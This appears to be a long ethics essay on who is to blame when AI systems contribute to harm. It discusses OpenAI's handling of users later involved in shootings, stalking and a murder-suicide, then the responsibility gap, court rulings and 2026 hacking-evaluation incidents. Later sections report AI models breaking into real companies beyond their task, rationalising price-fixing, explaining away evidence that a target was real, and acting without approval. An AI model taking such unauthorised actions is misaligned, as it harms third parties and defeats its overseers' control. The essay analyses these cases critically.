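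OpenAI faces two complaints, that it helped the user and that it kept quiet, and not all of its defences address both. If it could not have known about the plan, it has a good excuse for both. If it had no duty to warn, it has an answer to the second complaint even if it did know. The point about factual information addresses only the first, since a company might tell a murderer nothing useful and still know what he was going to do.

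Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) defends the company by arguing that ChatGPT gave neutral answers to questions that were not obviously murderous. Each question may well have looked innocent by itself, since students ask when the canteen is busy and hunters ask about ammunition. But a shop assistant who had just spent an hour discussing guns and famous shootings with a customer would hear a question about crowds differently. The timing of Ikner's questions therefore matters. Even a careful reader might have missed the pattern if he scattered them over months of homework and small talk, but if he asked most of them in one sitting, OpenAI would find it much harder to say that nobody could have known.

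### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account eight months before she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, so it had some warning about her. An automated system had flagged the account, and employees had then read her conversations. About a dozen employees were involved, and some wanted to contact the police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson, the law firm that represents many of the victims.

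In late February 2026, about two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy wrote to the Canadian government to explain the company's decision (O'Leary, 2026). She said staff had not found "credible and imminent planning", which the company's rules required before it would tell the police. She added that OpenAI had since made those rules more flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means or timing of an attack. Under the new rules, it would report the same account.

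A change of policy after a disaster doesn't prove that the old policy was careless, since the company may have learned from the disaster. But if the conversations of June 2025 would be enough for a report today, as O'Leary's letter indicates, OpenAI cannot say that it lacked the facts. It has to defend the rule it applied to those conversations, in particular its apparent expectation that someone planning a murder would tell a chatbot the details.

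The date of the change also matters, because OpenAI may have adopted the new rules before the shooting. O'Leary wrote that it had been revising them over "several months". If so, we would want to know why it didn't review the accounts it had banned under the old rules. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, later said that OpenAI would re-examine the cases it had flagged earlier, but the company did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

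Seven families sued in April 2026, and 30 more people who had been at the school sued in September. They accuse OpenAI of failing to tell the police and of aiding the shooter. The September lawsuits also allege that the safety team had judged Van Rootselaar a credible threat to real people and that officials in charge of public relations overruled the team (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claims about public relations false and said that the executive the plaintiffs blame took no part in the decision.

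This dispute matters for judging how much blame OpenAI deserves. If trained staff weighed a troubled young woman's privacy against a danger they thought remote, and got it wrong, they made a mistake, perhaps a negligent one, but they were trying to do right by everyone involved. If executives instead kept quiet to avoid bad publicity, they treated other people's lives as less important than the company's image. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police, but an apology would be appropriate in either case.

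British Columbia's government also sued OpenAI in September. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports its claim that a single telephone call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the shooting. That is possible but not certain, because the call would have come eight months before the shooting. Officers might have found weapons or got her treatment, or they might have talked briefly at the door and left. If a visit would have achieved nothing, OpenAI might still be to blame for not calling, but it would be harder to blame it for the deaths.

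OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in Canadian courts. It has also asked the American court to dismiss them, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting her conversations selectively. The plaintiffs say that updates in the autumn of 2025 made it easier for her to get violent material. OpenAI replies that she complained about the newer versions, said she would switch to another company's AI, and then used ChatGPT over 90% less.

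The 1,800 refusals support OpenAI's claim that its chatbot mostly didn't help her, but they are less helpful to its claim that it had no reason to warn anyone. A shopkeeper who had turned the same customer away 1,800 times would have noticed her. OpenAI can reply that a program did the refusing and that its staff may have seen very little of it. It also says that it did not discover her second account until after the shooting. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't explain why so many refusals did not bring the account to anyone's attention.

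### A stalking case and a murder-suicide

In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI anonymously, alleging that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her and encouraged him to threaten her. She alleges that it also wrote false clinical reports describing her as dangerous, which he sent to her family and colleagues. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), she also alleges that an automated system flagged and shut down his account in August 2025. The next day, she says, an employee reviewed the account, which contained the names of people he was targeting, decided the suspension was a mistake and restored it.

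OpenAI suspended the account on 8 April, when it says it first learned of the situation. The woman says she had already sent the company a notice of abuse and it did nothing. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer order. This emergency order is not a finding against OpenAI, but it does show that losing the use of a chatbot for a few weeks was a small burden on the man compared with the immediate danger the woman believed she was in.

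In the last case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Both estates are suing OpenAI, hers in a California state court and his in a federal court. His estate alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his paranoia over hundreds of hours and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. It also says that OpenAI knew the chatbot was risky for mentally ill users and rushed the release anyway. The allegation about what OpenAI knew concerns vulnerable users in general, so it could be true even if nobody at the company had heard of Soelberg.

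OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the son's case or pause it until the state court had dealt with the mother's. Judge Richard Seeborg refused, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, but he did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault. One of his reasons, which is also useful for moral judgement, was that the risk the company knew about might differ between Soelberg's violence towards himself and his violence towards his mother.

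This distinction matters a great deal if the complaint is that nobody warned Adams, because evidence that a man may hurt himself is not a reason to warn his mother that she is in danger. It matters less if the complaint is about how OpenAI designed ChatGPT. A chatbot that doesn't agree with a user's delusions is safer for him and for everyone around him, so the company had a reason to build one whichever danger it had in mind.

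### When does a company know about one person?

We can think of a company's knowledge as growing in stages. At first it knows only that some of its users are dangerous. Then one of them types something alarming, and the company's computers store the message. A program may flag the message, and an employee may read it and conclude that the user is a threat.

The company doesn't know everything stored on its computers. A post office that carries a threatening letter doesn't know what is inside the envelope. A chatbot, unlike a post office, has to process the words to answer them, but that doesn't mean any person has understood them. If storing a message counted as knowing its contents, OpenAI would know the secrets of hundreds of millions of people and have a duty to act on all of them.

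When a program flags a conversation, the company first has evidence about one person rather than about users as a group. That evidence is weaker the more often the program is wrong. Once an employee has read the conversation, the company can no longer claim it did not know what the user wrote, although it may still reasonably misjudge what the user meant.

A company that stays at an early stage because nobody reads the flagged conversations is to blame for its own ignorance.

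On the public evidence, OpenAI had reached the fourth stage with Van Rootselaar, since its staff had read her conversations. The plaintiffs allege that it had reached the fifth. The woman in the stalking case says an employee had also read her former boyfriend's conversations. In the Florida case, the two sides disagree about whether OpenAI had any usable evidence about Ikner before the attack.

Companies have less excuse for ignoring a victim's report than for missing a pattern among millions of conversations. If the stalking victim did write to OpenAI, the company had an account from someone who knew the man and could describe what he was doing. Checking her complaint would not have required monitoring other users.

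### How many false alarms?

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are plotting to kill someone. Even a detector that caught 90% of the plotters and wrongly flagged only 0.01% of everyone else would flag more than a hundred innocent people for every plotter it caught.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real plotters | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everyone else | About 10,000 | About 99,989,900 | 99,999,900 |

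The detector flags about 10,090 people, and 90 of them are plotters, so the chance that a flagged user is a plotter is about 0.9%. That is far higher than the one-in-a-million chance before the flag, but the user is still more than 99% likely to be harmless. He may be writing a thriller, or he may be furious with his boss but have no intention of acting on it.

If the company passed every flag to the police, officers would visit about 112 people for each real plotter they found. Some people would think that worthwhile if it prevented a massacre. But armed officers would question the other 111 about their private conversations, and a few of those visits might go badly wrong.

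Human review can greatly improve these numbers. Suppose employees read all 10,090 conversations, recognise 80% of the real plotters and clear 99% of the innocent. They would report 72 plotters and about 100 innocent people, so around 42% of those reported would be plotters. At 20 minutes a conversation, the reading would take about 3,400 hours, or roughly a year's work for two employees. A large company could not plausibly claim that it can't afford this.

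The reviewers would also clear 18 real plotters, on top of the 10 the detector missed. So even a company with a very good system will sometimes read a killer's messages and clear them. If OpenAI's reviewer did restore a stalker's account, that may have been carelessness or a mistake that a careful reviewer could make. To know which, we would need to see what the reviewer saw, including whether the names of the people the stalker was targeting stood out.

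Tumbler Ridge seems to be a different kind of error. O'Leary said that the conversations staff read did not meet the company's threshold, not that staff had misread them. So we have to ask where the threshold should have been.

Lowering the threshold would flag more innocent people. Suppose a more sensitive setting catches 95% of plotters but wrongly flags 0.1% of other users. The detector would find five more plotters and flag about 90,000 more innocent people, or 18,000 for each extra plotter. The company might reasonably decide to have somebody read all those conversations but use a higher threshold for sending names to the police.

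The figures in this example are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If 10,000 of the 100 million users were plotters, nearly half of the people the original detector flagged, before any human review, would be plotters.

### Privacy and people who want help

Geist (2026) argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that a legal duty to report users to the police would encourage companies to watch them more closely. He also doubts that the duty would stop at chatbots, because technology companies handle nearly everything people write, including emails and documents stored online. He would prefer companies to publish their rules for going to the police and the number of reports they make each year.

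Geist thinks we should judge OpenAI by its procedures and whether it followed them. That standard is fair to the employees, who should not have to guess what their employer wants, but too generous to the company, which can follow a bad rule perfectly. Publishing the rules would help, because outsiders could then object to a threshold before anyone got hurt.

According to Edelson, OpenAI also told a newspaper that reporting people too readily could distress young users if officers arrived unannounced. That seems a serious concern for the 10,000 innocent people in our example, even if it sounds weak beside eight deaths. Many of them would be teenagers, and some would already be struggling.

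Reporting users to the police may also discourage people from seeking help. Somebody who has frightening thoughts about hurting others might confide in a chatbot because he is ashamed to tell anyone else, and it might persuade him to see a doctor. If he expects to be reported, he may say nothing and get no help. This objection is strongest against reporting thoughts, such as a man's fear of his own temper, and weakest against reporting preparations, because someone who has picked a school and a day for an attack has given up much of his claim to confidentiality.

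The strength of the objection depends on how many people would be put off and what the chatbot would have said to them, both of which are hard to measure. Driving away a violent user is dangerous if the chatbot is likely to calm him, but it might be better to lose him as a user if the chatbot is likely to agree with him, as Soelberg's estate says ChatGPT did with Soelberg.

### Is keeping quiet as bad as helping?

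The philosopher James Rachels compared two men who each stand to inherit money if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones goes in meaning to do the same, sees the boy slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thought Jones was no better than Smith, and concluded that letting someone die isn't in itself better than killing them.

Jones is a poor model for OpenAI, however, because he wanted the boy dead. A better comparison is Tessa, a librarian. In one version, a visitor tells her that he wants to shoot commuters, then asks when the station is busiest, and she looks it up for him. In another, she overhears him telling a friend about the plan and tells no one. Both are appalling, but most of us would think the first somewhat worse, because there she helped with his plan rather than only failing to stop it.

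The gap between them is small because she could easily have made a telephone call. It would be wider if she had overheard only a vague remark and calling would have meant sending the police to the home of a man who was probably joking. The blame for helping or for keeping quiet therefore depends on the case, and failing to pass on a clear threat can be worse than giving a little help to someone who seemed slightly odd.

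A company should need much less evidence to refuse a user's request than to report him to the police, because an innocent person who is refused loses an answer, while one who is reported may get a visit from the police. The company can also take intermediate steps, such as asking an employee to read the conversation or closing the account. Ikner's questions might have been suspicious enough for ChatGPT to stop answering, even if they were too ambiguous to justify a call to the police.

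This also explains how OpenAI could ban Van Rootselaar without reporting her and still be consistent. A ban would have done her little harm if she had been innocent. But it could offer other people little protection, because she could open another account, as she did, or use another company's chatbot. A ban also makes the company likely to see less of what the person is planning. A company that considers someone dangerous enough to ban should at least ask what that person is likely to do next.

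OpenAI denies that it has the duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. That duty comes from a California case, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student, Prosenjit Poddar, told a university psychologist he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows or should know that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Justice William Clark dissented, partly because he feared patients would stop confiding in their therapists.

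A therapist has met the patient, is trained to assess him, and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and can't see their faces. These differences are good reasons to expect OpenAI to notice less than a therapist would, but weaker reasons to expect less of it once its own staff have noticed something and discussed it.

Requiring an identifiable victim may make sense as a limit on lawsuits, but it matters less morally. If a stranger on a train told us he was going to attack a school, we would tell someone even if he hadn't named a particular child.

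### Does monitoring create a duty to act?

A company might complain that it is being punished for its diligence. If OpenAI had never built a system to detect violent users, nobody could accuse it of ignoring what the system found. Less careful competitors may have had equally dangerous users without knowing it.

The complaint is unjustified because a company has a duty to look as well as a duty to act. The duty to look comes from the danger, as the duty to have safeguards does, so a company can't escape it by choosing not to monitor. The duty to act comes from what the company finds, whether or not it had to look. Someone walking home has no duty to peer through windows, but if she happens to see a man beating a child, she can't excuse herself by saying that she needn't have looked.

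Monitoring may add to both duties if the public relies on it. OpenAI has said publicly that it notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. A parent or a government might reasonably conclude that somebody is keeping watch and put less effort into other precautions. The company then has a duty to them to keep watch in the way it has described.

None of this settles exactly what a company should do with a frightening conversation. CIPPIC, a law clinic in Canada, complains that lawmakers there have left this gap open by concentrating on who may use chatbots. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are those who make money from them. He would require companies to report violent threats, but Geist would regard that as a mistake.

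Marple and Geist disagree mainly about the harm that mistakes would do. Marple is thinking of the plotters a company fails to report, and Geist of the innocent people it would report to the police. In our example, neither man could tell who was right without the detector's error rates and the results of the human review, which the companies currently hold. A rule requiring companies to disclose these figures would help both sides without requiring companies to report any more users.

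## When the AI system chose the harmful means itself

Neil wanted Joan's money, and his chatbot wrote what he asked for. AI agents can now work for hours without supervision, so they may also do harm that nobody asked for.

Suppose Priya owns a small hotel and tells an AI agent to increase her winter profits. The agent contacts the AI agent of the hotel across the road, and the two agree to raise both hotels' prices. Several hundred guests overpay as a result. Price-fixing is illegal in most countries, and Priya never asked for it and would have refused if asked.

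An AI system could plausibly choose harmful means itself. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude Fable 5 had rationalised price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical.

### Judging a user whose request was innocent

Priya's goal was lawful, so we have to judge how she supervised the agent. If its weekly report mentioned an "understanding" with the other hotel, and she read this and let the agent continue, she is to blame from then on. If she never opened the reports, her ignorance may itself be a fault, and a worse one if she had told the agent to make money by any means, because that would have given her more reason to check what it was doing.

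But suppose the reports mentioned only the extra income, and the agent's maker had advertised it as safe to leave in charge of a business. Then it is hard to see what Priya did wrong. She should still refund the guests once she finds out, because she has no right to keep their money, but the refund isn't a punishment.

Bonifield, in *Meta rogue ai agent security incident*, describes a real case in which an engineer at Meta asked an internal AI agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent also posted a public reply without being asked, and its advice was wrong. As a result, some employees had unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours. Meta said that nobody had mishandled any user data. The engineer did nothing obviously wrong by asking for an analysis. We would want to know whether anyone should have checked the advice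 before acting on it, and why the agent could post without a person's approval.

### The argument that nobody is to blame

Sometimes everyone involved seems to have an excuse. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). With an ordinary machine, he thought, we can usually blame the operator if they ignored the manual, and the manufacturer if the machine failed even though the operator followed it. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither could have predicted. One of his examples is a lift that learns from the movements of people in an office building and one day leaves an executive stranded on a high floor.

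Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) gives the example of an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. The aircraft has correctly identified them as surrendering but may, for instance, have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and they could not control what it later learned. The officer sent the aircraft but did not choose the target. Sparrow thinks we cannot hold the aircraft itself responsible, even though it chose the target, because it cannot suffer and so nothing we did to it would count as punishment.

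Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, sets out the worry in terms of the control and knowledge conditions, although he himself thinks AI leaves us with too many responsible people, not too few. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody fully controls what a learning system does, and nobody can foresee all of it.
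3. So some of the harm that learning systems do is not any person's fault.
4. The system can't be to blame either.
5. So nobody is to blame for some of the harm that learning systems do.

Matthias thought that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap. Sparrow went further and concluded that armies should not use weapons if nobody can answer for the deaths they cause, because fighting a war justly requires somebody to answer for them.

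The argument is weakest between its second and third steps. As with John and the treadmill, foreseeing that somebody might get hurt is enough for responsibility. An agent's maker may know that it sometimes breaks rules to reach a goal, even if nobody can predict exactly what it will do. Full control isn't necessary either, since a driver can be responsible for a crash on ice without having full control of the car.

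### Releasing an unpredictable system is a choice

The most common reply is that people control whether to use the system at all. A farmer who brings a bull to a village fair, knowing that it sometimes charges at strangers, can't excuse himself by saying that the bull decided whom to gore, because he decided to bring it. In the same way, a company that releases an agent it knows to be unpredictable has made a choice that we can judge by the usual tests of foresight and due care. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* makes the related proposal that, when nobody seems responsible for a harm, responsibility should fall mainly on people who controlled what made the harm possible and expected to benefit personally.

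Sparrow compared the makers of an autonomous machine to parents, whom we don't hold responsible for what their children do after leaving home. He thought that the more freely the machine makes its own decisions, the less fair it is to blame the people who made it or deployed it. But developers, unlike parents, can test an agent on thousands of simulated jobs before releasing it, require it to ask permission before spending money, and switch it off.

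This reply covers most commercial cases, including Priya's if the maker's own tests had shown its agent fixing prices. It doesn't cover a maker who tested carefully and found nothing, but whose agent then caused a kind of harm that nobody had thought of. It also doesn't cover Priya herself if she reasonably believed the advertisement, because she didn't know the agent was unpredictable when she chose to use it.

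It also leaves nobody as much to blame as a human pilot would have been, though someone is still to blame. A pilot who deliberately bombed surrendering men would be a war criminal. The officer who sent Sparrow's aircraft may have been reckless, but he did not decide to kill prisoners. Anyone who thinks someone must be guilty of murder for such a killing will still see a gap in responsibility.

### Volunteering to answer for a machine

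Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior officer could agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon did. The officer would know the terms before accepting the post, so it would be fair to hold her to them. A company could do the same for an AI agent by promising to compensate anyone it harms, whether or not the company was careless.

This works best for compensation and explanation. If Priya's supplier had made such a promise, her guests would know whom to ask for their money, even if no test could have revealed the problem. But a promise cannot make somebody guilty, just as a mother who offers to go to prison for her son does not become guilty of his crime. This also doesn't help victims when nobody volunteers, and the companies most likely to volunteer are probably not the ones we should worry about.

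Oimann and Tollon (2024) trace much of the debate to an older question about which comes first, being responsible or the practice of holding people responsible. If being responsible comes first, no agreement can change whether someone was at fault. If the practice comes first, as Strawson is often thought to have believed, a society could perhaps close the responsibility gap by changing what it expects of people who use autonomous machines. But the change would have to seem fair to the people it exposed to blame.

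### What people owe when nobody is to blame

A third reply is that sometimes no one may be to blame, but someone can still be responsible in the other senses. A company may have to explain what its system did, pay for the damage and stop it happening again, even if no one expected the harm.

However, these kinds of responsibility can also have gaps. *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* (Khomkhunsorn, 2025) argues that there is no gap in culpability, but that there are gaps in accountability (being able to explain what happened) and active responsibility (making sure beforehand that nothing goes wrong). A company might accept that it owes an explanation but be unable to give one, because nobody fully understands why the model acted as it did.

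The philosopher Hyungrae Noh, of Pusan National University, goes further in a paper published in the journal *Topoi* in November 2025. According to EMSNow's *Pusan National University Study Reveals Need for a Shared Responsibility*, he objects that traditional theories tie responsibility to human capacities such as intention and free will, which he thinks makes it practically impossible to hold either AI systems or the people around them responsible. He would instead spread responsibility across the network of people and machines, and treat it mainly as a duty to find and correct faults. He adds that people in experiments already tend to think this way.

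Noh's proposal is most useful for harms that nobody could have expected. Priya, her supplier and the other hotel would all have to help put things right, and none of them could refuse because they had meant well. The proposal is less useful when somebody was careless. If the supplier had ignored its own test results, Priya's guests could reasonably want it to admit that it had wronged them, as well as fix the fault. A shared duty is also easy to leave to somebody else, so each person's part would have to be definite. It is unclear what giving the agent a share of the duty would add, since it has no money to repay the guests and only people can decide to retrain it.

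Noh is probably too pessimistic about the traditional theories. They make it hard to blame anyone for intending a harm that only the machine pursued, but they allow us to blame people for negligence.

### The tests that reached real companies

In several incidents that companies disclosed in 2026, AI developers were testing how well their models could hack, and the models broke into the systems of real companies. Those companies had nothing to do with the tests, and no outside user was involved.

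OpenAI itself ran the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) said that it had prompted the models to pursue advanced hacking in an environment that should have been isolated, and had turned off the filters that normally block such work. One agent wrote in its reasoning that its instructions were to attack a particular target, not an outside company. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concluded that its models had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed" and that the incident should never have occurred.

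The other tests involved Irregular, a company that specialises in testing AI models' hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic's prompt described the test environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and a fourth in September. In August, Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular, which said it was the same issue Anthropic had already disclosed. In September, The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reported Google's statement that its model had entered three websites it took to be part of the test.

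| Company | Who set up the test | The model's instructions | The company's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | To pursue advanced hacking | The models acted against the aims of their tasks, and OpenAI had not applied its strongest safeguards or responded well to early signs |
| Anthropic | Irregular, with a prompt from Anthropic | To find a hidden piece of information, in a simulation with no internet access | In July, mostly an operational failure; in September, also biased reasoning and recklessness in the models |
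| Meta | Irregular | Not reported | An error by Irregular gave the model internet access; Meta was still investigating in August |
| Google | Irregular | Not reported | The model stopped once it recognised that the companies were real |

### Are these clear cases of developer responsibility?

In one respect these cases are simpler than any jailbreak, because no stranger's free choice comes between what the developers did and the harm. The developers trained the models, told them to hack something and left off the usual safeguards. So they clearly owed the victims an explanation, help with repairs and better precautions in future.

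It is less clear how much they are to blame. None of them wanted its model to attack a real company, and there is no evidence that anyone in charge knew it was happening and let it continue, so any blame has to be for negligence.

The case against OpenAI is strong, mainly because of what the company itself reported. One of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the attack. In early July the agents' activity caused a fault in OpenAI's systems. Staff repaired it and resumed the tests, but the leaders who dealt with the fault did not know how much the agents had been communicating with one another. OpenAI also widely used a tool to monitor its models' written reasoning, but not on these tests. The company later found that the tool, in its current form, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging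 Face.

OpenAI can fairly say that the agents used flaws nobody had known about, which is a good excuse for not having repaired them. But it hardly excuses running the tests without the monitoring, because monitoring is meant to catch what other precautions miss. If the team that saw the warning signs never told the people who resumed the tests, that excuses those people much more than it excuses the company.

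Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. California alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI said in August that its own security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that its staff linked the alert to Hugging Face the next day. Either way, the alert came more than a week after the intrusion began.

OpenAI's responsibility also depends on what it should have expected. The day before it admitted its part in the attack, it described a different model that had escaped from a test and posted on a public website, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). That escape counts against OpenAI only if it happened long enough before the attack for the company to learn from it.

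Anthropic and Irregular missed a much simpler precaution, which was to check that the computer was offline before telling a model to attack whatever it could find. Anthropic accepted that live monitoring and careful checks of internet access could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It had hired a specialist, and we can normally rely on specialists, but it also supplied the model, removed the safeguards and wrote an untrue prompt. A check would have taken very little effort, so Learned Hand's rule would almost certainly require one.

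Anthropic's change of mind between July and September affects who was at fault. In July it thought that its models had attacked real companies because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything was part of the simulation. If so, the main fault lay in how Anthropic and Irregular had set up the test. In September Anthropic decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now thought the models had explained away good evidence that the internet was real. In that case, part of the fault lay in their training, for which Irregular was not responsible.

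Anthropic tested this by rerunning each model from points in the original records, with changes to the information it was given. Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack even when there was clearer evidence that the target was real, and stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer instructions might well have protected the older model's victim, but they would probably have done less for the victims of Mythos 5.

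Calling a model "reckless" does not shift the blame onto it. Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same behaviour in its models, which suggests that it could have foreseen some trouble, although its tests had not indicated anything this serious. It searched the model's training for the origin of the biased reasoning and could not find a single cause. Anthropic was willing to explain the behaviour but could do so only in part, which is the kind of accountability gap that worries Khomkhunsorn.

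Anthropic also wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This resembles what Champagne and Tonkens had in mind, but Anthropic was promising to fix things, not admitting that everything was its fault. It deserves some credit for looking, because the two victims it managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions and might never have known about them.

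We know too little about the Meta and Google tests to say much about blame. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, reported that Meta had promised a full account, and quoted Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who was surprised that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had not anticipated such incidents and were not monitoring their models in real time. Google can say that its model stopped by itself, which is better than carrying on, but the model had already entered three companies' systems. Google also has the excuse that its incidents took place in May, before any company had disclosed one, so it could not have learned from the others' mistakes. A company that left the same connection open in 2027 would not have that excuse.

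In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model also took unauthorised actions on the internet, but in this case the testers had deliberately given it access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Testers may have a good reason to do this, since a realistic test can reveal more. But they can't call the connection an accident, and they have a stronger duty to watch what the model does with it.

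### Who "accesses" a computer when an agent does?

In the summer of 2026, a US appeals court dealt with a related question in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose web browser has an AI assistant that can use Amazon's shop on a customer's behalf. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Amazon refused permission before the browser came out, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's shop while the case continued.

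On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. Shumaker reports that the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court concluded that the customer had "accessed" Amazon's computers, so Amazon would probably lose its claim that Perplexity had accessed them.

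The choice between the customer and Perplexity was not obvious. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", because it relies on directions from the user and on instructions from Perplexity's servers. Its reliance on those servers could be used as an argument against Perplexity. According to Stockopedia, one judge suggested at the June hearing that the customer might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter. The digital rights group EFF, which supported Perplexity in court, thinks the ruling is right because customers, not Perplexity, operate the tool.

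The ruling is narrow. It concerned a temporary order, and Amazon asked on 18 August for a larger group of the court's judges to rehear the case, as FindLaw reports. According to Shumaker, the court did not set a general rule about who answers for an agent's acts, and relied on how this particular assistant worked.

Its reasoning fits a customer who wanted the assistant to visit Amazon, but is much less helpful when the agent chose the harmful means. Suppose Priya's agent had guessed the other hotel's password and copied its bookings. If the agent is only a tool, Priya looks like the person who accessed the other hotel's computer, but the Act requires intentional access, and she didn't intend it. The same problem would arise if a prosecutor charged OpenAI's staff over the Hugging Face break-in, since they meant the models to hack something, but not that company. One of the judges asked at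 the hearing whether an AI agent ever has intent. If it doesn't, and no person intended the break-in, there may be nobody this law can punish.

That would be a gap in one statute, and it would not show that nobody was at fault.

### California's answer to "the AI did it"

A California law, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants from making one version of the responsibility gap argument. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a person or company sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

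The law doesn't let Priya or her supplier escape liability simply by saying that the supplier's agent acted alone. But the guests would still have to prove their case, and Priya and the supplier can still bring evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it and how far other people were at fault.

The foresight defence allows a better version of Matthias's argument. A defendant can no longer argue that the machine did it, but can still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected any machine to do this. That is a sensible place to draw the line, because the second argument can be a real excuse and can be checked against evidence. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI under Californian law, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that no human directed the attack. It could argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, and the court would then have to consider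 what OpenAI's staff saw in late May.

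## Common errors in assigning blame

Most people who judge an AI case have only read a news story about it. Jurors see far more evidence, but they can make some of the same mistakes. Psychologists have begun to measure how people assign blame when a human and an AI system both contribute to a harm, and their results help identify the common mistakes.

### Henry and the bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with volunteers from Britain and the United States. Each volunteer read a short story in which a man called Henry Brown and an AI system both played a part in hacking hundreds of bank accounts. The volunteers then rated, from 0 to 100, how much Henry and the AI had each caused the losses, how much each was to blame, and how well each could have foreseen what would happen. Each rating had its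 own scale, so volunteers could blame the AI without blaming Henry less.

In the second experiment, about 160 people read one of three versions of a story. When Henry told the AI to make money by hacking the bank, the average blame was 87 for Henry and 47 for the AI. When he only asked it to make money quickly, and the AI chose hacking on its own, Henry's average fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. The first experiment, with 50 people and nearly the same story, produced similar scores of 45 and 78. In the third version, Henry mentioned that he wanted money for a political campaign but didn't ask the AI for anything, and the AI decided that getting rich would increase its own influence. The scores were almost the same as when he asked for quick money, at 49 for Henry and 73 for the AI.

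People were right to blame Henry more when he ordered the crime, because he intended it only then. The score of 49 they gave him for only talking about his plans is much harder to defend. They also disagreed so much about that version that their scores were more scattered than random picks would have been.

The third experiment swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking. Together with the second experiment, it lets us compare the average blame given to a human and an AI that did the same thing.

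| What they did | Blame if Henry did it | Blame if the AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the bank because the other told them to | 87 | 47 |
| Asked the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose hacking as the way to make money | 94 | 74 |

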